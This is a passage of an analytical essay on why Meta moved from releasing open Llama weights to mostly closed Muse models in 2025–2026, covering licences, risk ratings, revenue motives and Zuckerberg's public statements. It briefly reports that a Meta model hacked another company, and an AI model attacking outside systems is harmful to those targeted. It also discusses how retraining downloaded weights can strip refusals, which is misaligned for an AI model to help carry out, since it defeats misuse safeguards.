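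Patel then asked whether Meta could use other companies' open models, now that there were several good ones. Zuckerberg said Meta needed its own because it wanted to control details such as size and speed. He also doubted that the others would keep releasing weights if Meta stopped, and pointed to Google's Android, which had started out open and become steadily more closed. He argued that some of Meta's competitors had kept their models closed until Llama put pressure on them, and might close them again.

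Zuckerberg now had a reason for Meta to keep releasing models even though other companies now did too, and in this exchange he did not repeat either of his 2024 limits. The argument is reasonable for companies that had started out closed, but he offered no evidence that DeepSeek's openness depended on Meta's. Less than three months later, his own staff were discussing the kind of retreat from openness that he feared other companies would make.

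### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta reorganised its AI work that summer. In June it agreed to invest in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. City AM's *Meta's Llama* puts the price at $14.3 billion. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reports that Meta got a 49% non-voting stake and that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new team. The team became part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined Meta's existing model, product and research groups with a new lab to build the next generation of models. Wang led the whole division, Nat Friedman ran AI products and applied research, and Shengjia Zhao became chief scientist of the new effort. Joelle Pineau, who had argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2 widely, had already left, as Fortune (2025) reported.

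In mid-July the New York Times, as quoted by Siegler, reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. It cited two people with knowledge of the matter. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness — that may be changing* adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of disappointing results, and that testing reportedly stopped when the new lab began work. Zuckerberg would have had to approve any change. A Meta spokesperson said the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it planned to keep releasing leading open models, though it had never released everything it developed.

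The report and Meta's denial can both be true, because the report was about a discussion rather than a decision, and Meta did not deny that the discussion happened. If the account of Behemoth is right, Meta first held the model back because it was not good enough, a reason not covered by either of the limits Zuckerberg had set in 2024.

### The memo and earnings call of 30 July

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public memo about giving everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals, Zuckerberg wrote that the world should share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible". But he said it would also raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Still, he wrote, building a free society requires Meta to "aim to empower people as much as possible".

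That sentence seems to limit the caution before it, but Zuckerberg did not say that empowering people means giving them weights. Elsewhere in the memo, he describes empowering them with an assistant that knows them well and glasses that see and hear what they do. Meta could supply both, and share the benefits of superintelligence widely, without letting anyone download a model. In the 2024 letter, which *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes for comparison, Zuckerberg had tied empowering people to open source, which he said would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies".

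Zuckerberg also did not define the safety concerns. He may have meant the cyber and weapons risks in the February framework, which he did not mention, or something new. He did not say who would decide, what finding would keep a model closed, or whether the caution applied already or only once superintelligence arrived. Nolan counted Zuckerberg's warning that AI might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" as one of the risks. But the memo presents that outcome as the alternative to personal empowerment, and Zuckerberg had already attributed a similar vision to others in the industry, who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally. The warning therefore doesn't support withholding weights, and could just as easily support releasing them.

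Later that day, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), a JPMorgan analyst asked Zuckerberg how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and greater returns on its spending. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," he answered. He said Meta had always released some models and not others, and he expected it to keep releasing leading ones. He gave three reasons for holding models back: some were becoming so large that few others could use them, releasing those might be "primarily helping competitors", and real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns".

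Zuckerberg was right that Meta had never promised to release everything, and safety had been one of his limits on releases in 2024. His view of competition had changed more. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared his answer with his 2024 letter, in which he had dismissed the concern about helping competitors that he now held.

Size alone is a weak reason to withhold a model's weights, because a very large model can still be useful to people who never run it. In April, Zuckerberg acknowledged that most developers could not run a model like Behemoth, but said that its "whole value" lay in distilling it into smaller ones that they could run. Size is a stronger reason when combined with competition, because the companies best able to run such a model directly include Meta's main rivals.

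Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the same call that she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, so Meta was not protecting sales of access to its models. But the models were becoming much more expensive to build. Meta expected capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before, and similar growth in 2026 as it added computing capacity for AI.

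## Why did Meta pull back, and do its 2026 releases fit the explanations?

According to Zuckerberg, there was little to explain, because Meta had always released some models and kept others. But he had also said in July 2025 that releasing the largest ones might mainly help competitors. Fortune (2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to the Scale AI deal that brought in Wang. The newsletter article *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta as a former open alternative to OpenAI that now competes by selling access cheaply. Wang blamed the danger of misuse. The software engineer Addy Osmani, who hoped Meta would reconsider, thought that competition, safety and regulation were all making it more cautious.

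Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different next steps for Meta. A company worried about misuse should keep a dangerous model's weights private until it can make them safe to release. A company that wants to sell access might publish the weights but stop other firms from reselling the model. If the change came from Wang, Meta should not have returned to open releases while he was in charge.

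### The Muse releases

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its methods and said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. People could use Muse Spark in Meta's apps, and some developers got a private preview, but nobody could download it. Meta did not present this as permanent. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include "new open source models". Axios, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*, reported that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself.

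| Date (2026) | Model | Access at release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with paid access for developers |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision announced on the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, Muse Model License |

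Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from a larger Muse model. It can run on a single consumer graphics card. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. These terms are more permissive than those of any Llama model.

On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and it did so nine weeks later under the name Muse Spark Open. In between, it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release that model's weights too. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act does not cover frontier models. Meta therefore has little regulatory relief to gain in Europe by opening its strongest models.

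Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and its benchmark results support the title. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports a score of 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), compared with 31.1 and 27.2 for two other American open-weight models. Chinese open models were better at coding. Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 76.4 for Meta's model.

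### Fear of misuse

In May, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta's earlier approach to open source no longer suited its most advanced models. According to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, he said Meta kept Muse Spark closed because it had found increased risks, including biological ones, early in training.

Meta's own assessment supports his claim. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published with the model, the company announced a stricter version of its Frontier AI Framework, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version covers loss of control over AI, which the original did not. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta rated the model without safeguards "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute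 substantially to one of the framework's threat scenarios. On some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, Muse Spark scored well above human experts.

Meta then set up its assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and added systems that detect persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns in a user's requests over time. With these safeguards, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower", which permits release. In Meta's tests, the assistant refused 98% of dangerous biology requests and 99.4% of those about chemical agents.

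Few of these protections would still work if people downloaded the weights, because Meta could neither monitor users nor stop them from removing the refusals. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed that users did not have the weights, and it measured the refusal rates on its own service. The lower rating therefore did not establish whether the weights were safe to publish. Since Meta's rules require it to keep a "high risk" model inside the company, Wang's explanation of the April decision is credible.

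This explanation fits 2025 less well, because senior staff had discussed a move to closed models by July of that year, when Meta was only beginning the work that led to Muse Spark.

The report also gives some reason to doubt how much harm Meta prevented by withholding the weights. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tests of the practical steps in making and using chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored higher than the best of the three on chemical threats (66.7 to 53.3) but lower on biological threats (50.0 to 56.3), and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an attack. Anyone could therefore already download a model that was about as dangerous on two of the three measures. The case for withholding Muse Spark's weights was weaker than its rating suggests, by the marginal-risk standard Meta had urged on the US government in 2024.

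Muse Spark Open is a harder test for Wang's explanation. Meta (2026) had also rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards, and the open model comes from the later 1.2, so it probably has at least as much dangerous knowledge. Meta responded with more safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by the Meta team behind the PyTorch programming tools, explains that this training was meant to make the model resist misuse without the protections of Meta's service. Meta said the resulting model met the release thresholds of its framework, which it had renamed again, this time to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

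That training helps against someone who downloads the model and asks it for help with a weapon. It helps much less against someone who retrains the model, and Meta's PyTorch team provided software for doing so on the day of the release. Developers have good reasons to want that software, but Meta did not say in its announcement whether it had tested versions retrained to remove refusals. It published detailed results with the weights but left the full evaluation report for later. If Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April because of the risk of misuse, it must have decided by October either that extra training was enough or that other open models had made the added danger small, but it has not said which.

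### Selling access

In 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. But in July 2026 the company opened the Meta Model API, its first paid service for developers to use its models in their own software. Developers can also choose a heavily discounted "Contributor" version if they let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. Meta gets neither the revenue nor the data when developers download a model instead.

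Muse Wonder extends the business to consumers. Meta built it for its personal agent app, Muse, and *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) describes it as part of a push for subscription income outside advertising. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. It also reports that Wang spoke of security and performance when he discussed the company's choices, though these reasons don't rule out a commercial one.

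The Muse Model License contains the strongest evidence that Meta wants to protect its sales. Developers may adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own products for free, as long as they display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and avoid military and critical infrastructure uses. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months.

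Suppose a hosting company with 5,000 customers takes in $30 million a year. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, it could sell access to the model without asking Meta because it has far fewer than 700 million monthly users. It can't do that with Muse Spark Open. The old clause kept out only a few very large companies, but the new one applies even to fairly small companies if they compete with Meta's own service.

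The clause also affects most of the people likely to use the model. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes. Meta showed the model running on two Mac Studio desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. Most developers don't have that hardware, so they will rent access from Meta or from a host such as Together AI or Fireworks AI. Muse Glimmer, which people can run on an ordinary graphics card, has no such clause, and Meta had less to gain from one.

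Commercial motives therefore explain the 2026 releases well, including why Meta could release the weights of a model it was also selling. They explain the 2025 retreat less well. Meta's chief financial officer expected no meaningful revenue from generative AI in 2025 or 2026, so Meta would have had to be protecting a business it had not yet started. That is possible, given how much it was spending.

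### Llama 4, LeCun and the new leaders

Yann LeCun, who had argued for releasing Llama 2 widely, announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. He was founding a company to work on systems that understand the physical world, remember and plan. He had pursued this research for years because he doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. He did not give openness as his reason for leaving.

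In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said that Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun was not a neutral source, and in the same interview he called Wang inexperienced. Still, his description of the benchmarks matches what LMArena had found about Maverick. If he is right, two of the explanations are linked, because Llama 4's failure led Meta to replace its AI leadership.

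The new leaders had a say in what Meta released. Wang and the company's director of alignment and risk were the main decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk ratings. But Wang was still in charge when Meta released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, so his arrival can't by itself explain why Meta closed its models. He also couldn't decide alone, since Zuckerberg controls the company.

Falling behind is a more ambiguous explanation, because doubters had used it in 2024 to explain why Meta was open. But a company that trails its rivals may also have little worth releasing, which fits the months after Llama 4 better. Meta never finished releasing the Llama 4 family, and Zuckerberg introduced his August 2026 promise of new open models with "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treats the announcement as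 another restart of a struggling strategy.

By August 2026, Zuckerberg also valued a lead over competitors more highly than he had in his 2024 letter. He wrote that month that companies copy each other's innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after launching the model, when it already had Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. This timing is consistent with wanting to be open without helping its closest rivals, though one release is too few to establish a policy.

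### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg made his new case for openness in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay published on 10 August. He told Heath in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026) that he wanted people to know his values before Meta released "substantially stronger models" and that the essay was partly a recruiting pitch.

Zuckerberg's argument develops the balance-of-power idea from his 2024 letter. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applied the same reasoning to hacking in 2024, and he now adds the example of Hugging Face, which relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. A recent incident involving Meta itself was less helpful to his argument. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark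 Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

Zuckerberg now had more of an answer to Patel's objection about biological weapons, which was that defences against disease are slow. He wants governments to approve new cures faster and to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. But capable models may weaken those physical controls too. Meta's April tests covered whether a model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Zuckerberg also writes that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples start to appear, but Meta could not recall any weights it had already released.

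The lawyer example shows a more basic gap in the argument, because everyone could have such a lawyer through an app without downloading a model. Most of what Zuckerberg promises in the essay is this kind of access, either free or paid for through an auction of computing power. In September, The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported an interview in which he criticised laboratories that train advanced models and don't release them at all. Meta could therefore launch Muse Wonder as a closed model a few weeks later without contradicting him. But users of a closed model depend on its owner, and Zuckerberg had complained in 2024 about a similar dependence on Apple.

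His more specific argument for open weights concerns China. He wants American open models to be the best in the world, but opposes restricting foreign ones. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) highlighted his complaint that American rules favour foreign laboratories. He also defends distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe", while OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the government for help against it. Until July 2024, Meta itself banned the use of Llama's outputs to train rival models. Its interests have changed since then because it is trying to catch up, and now has more to learn from others' models than it has to protect.

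Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This takes some authority away from executives such as Wang. Heath called it a meaningful check but noted that Zuckerberg's special voting shares let him effectively choose the board. The directors could stop Meta from publishing dangerous weights, but Zuckerberg gave them no part in deciding whether to withhold safe ones for business reasons.

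Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so benefits from them, welcomed Meta back as one of the "OGs of open source LLMs". Critics of the essay focused more on what Meta stood to gain. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes a future "primarily good for Meta". Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". The marketing site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising". Meta's advertising business had just brought in $59.36 billion in a quarter and was paying for the computing. Roy Austin's criticism in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) is notable because he used to be Meta's vice-president of civil rights, though he granted that the essay seemed refreshing at first glance. Meta's self-interest is a reason to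 look at which models Zuckerberg applies his argument to, even though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Was release always conditional?

Zuckerberg's claim that Meta's thinking had not changed fits the mixed releases of 2026, but this may be weak evidence for the claim, because almost any set of releases would fit a policy of releasing some models and withholding others.

His own wording in August also counts against it. He wrote that Meta would "resume" releasing open models, which concedes that it had stopped.

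Meta's 2026 releases fit better with the business limit Zuckerberg described to Patel in 2024, which depended on whether the model was becoming the product. Muse Wonder, which Meta kept closed, is the clearest case so far. Meta built it for an app and hopes people will subscribe to it, which was never true of Llama.
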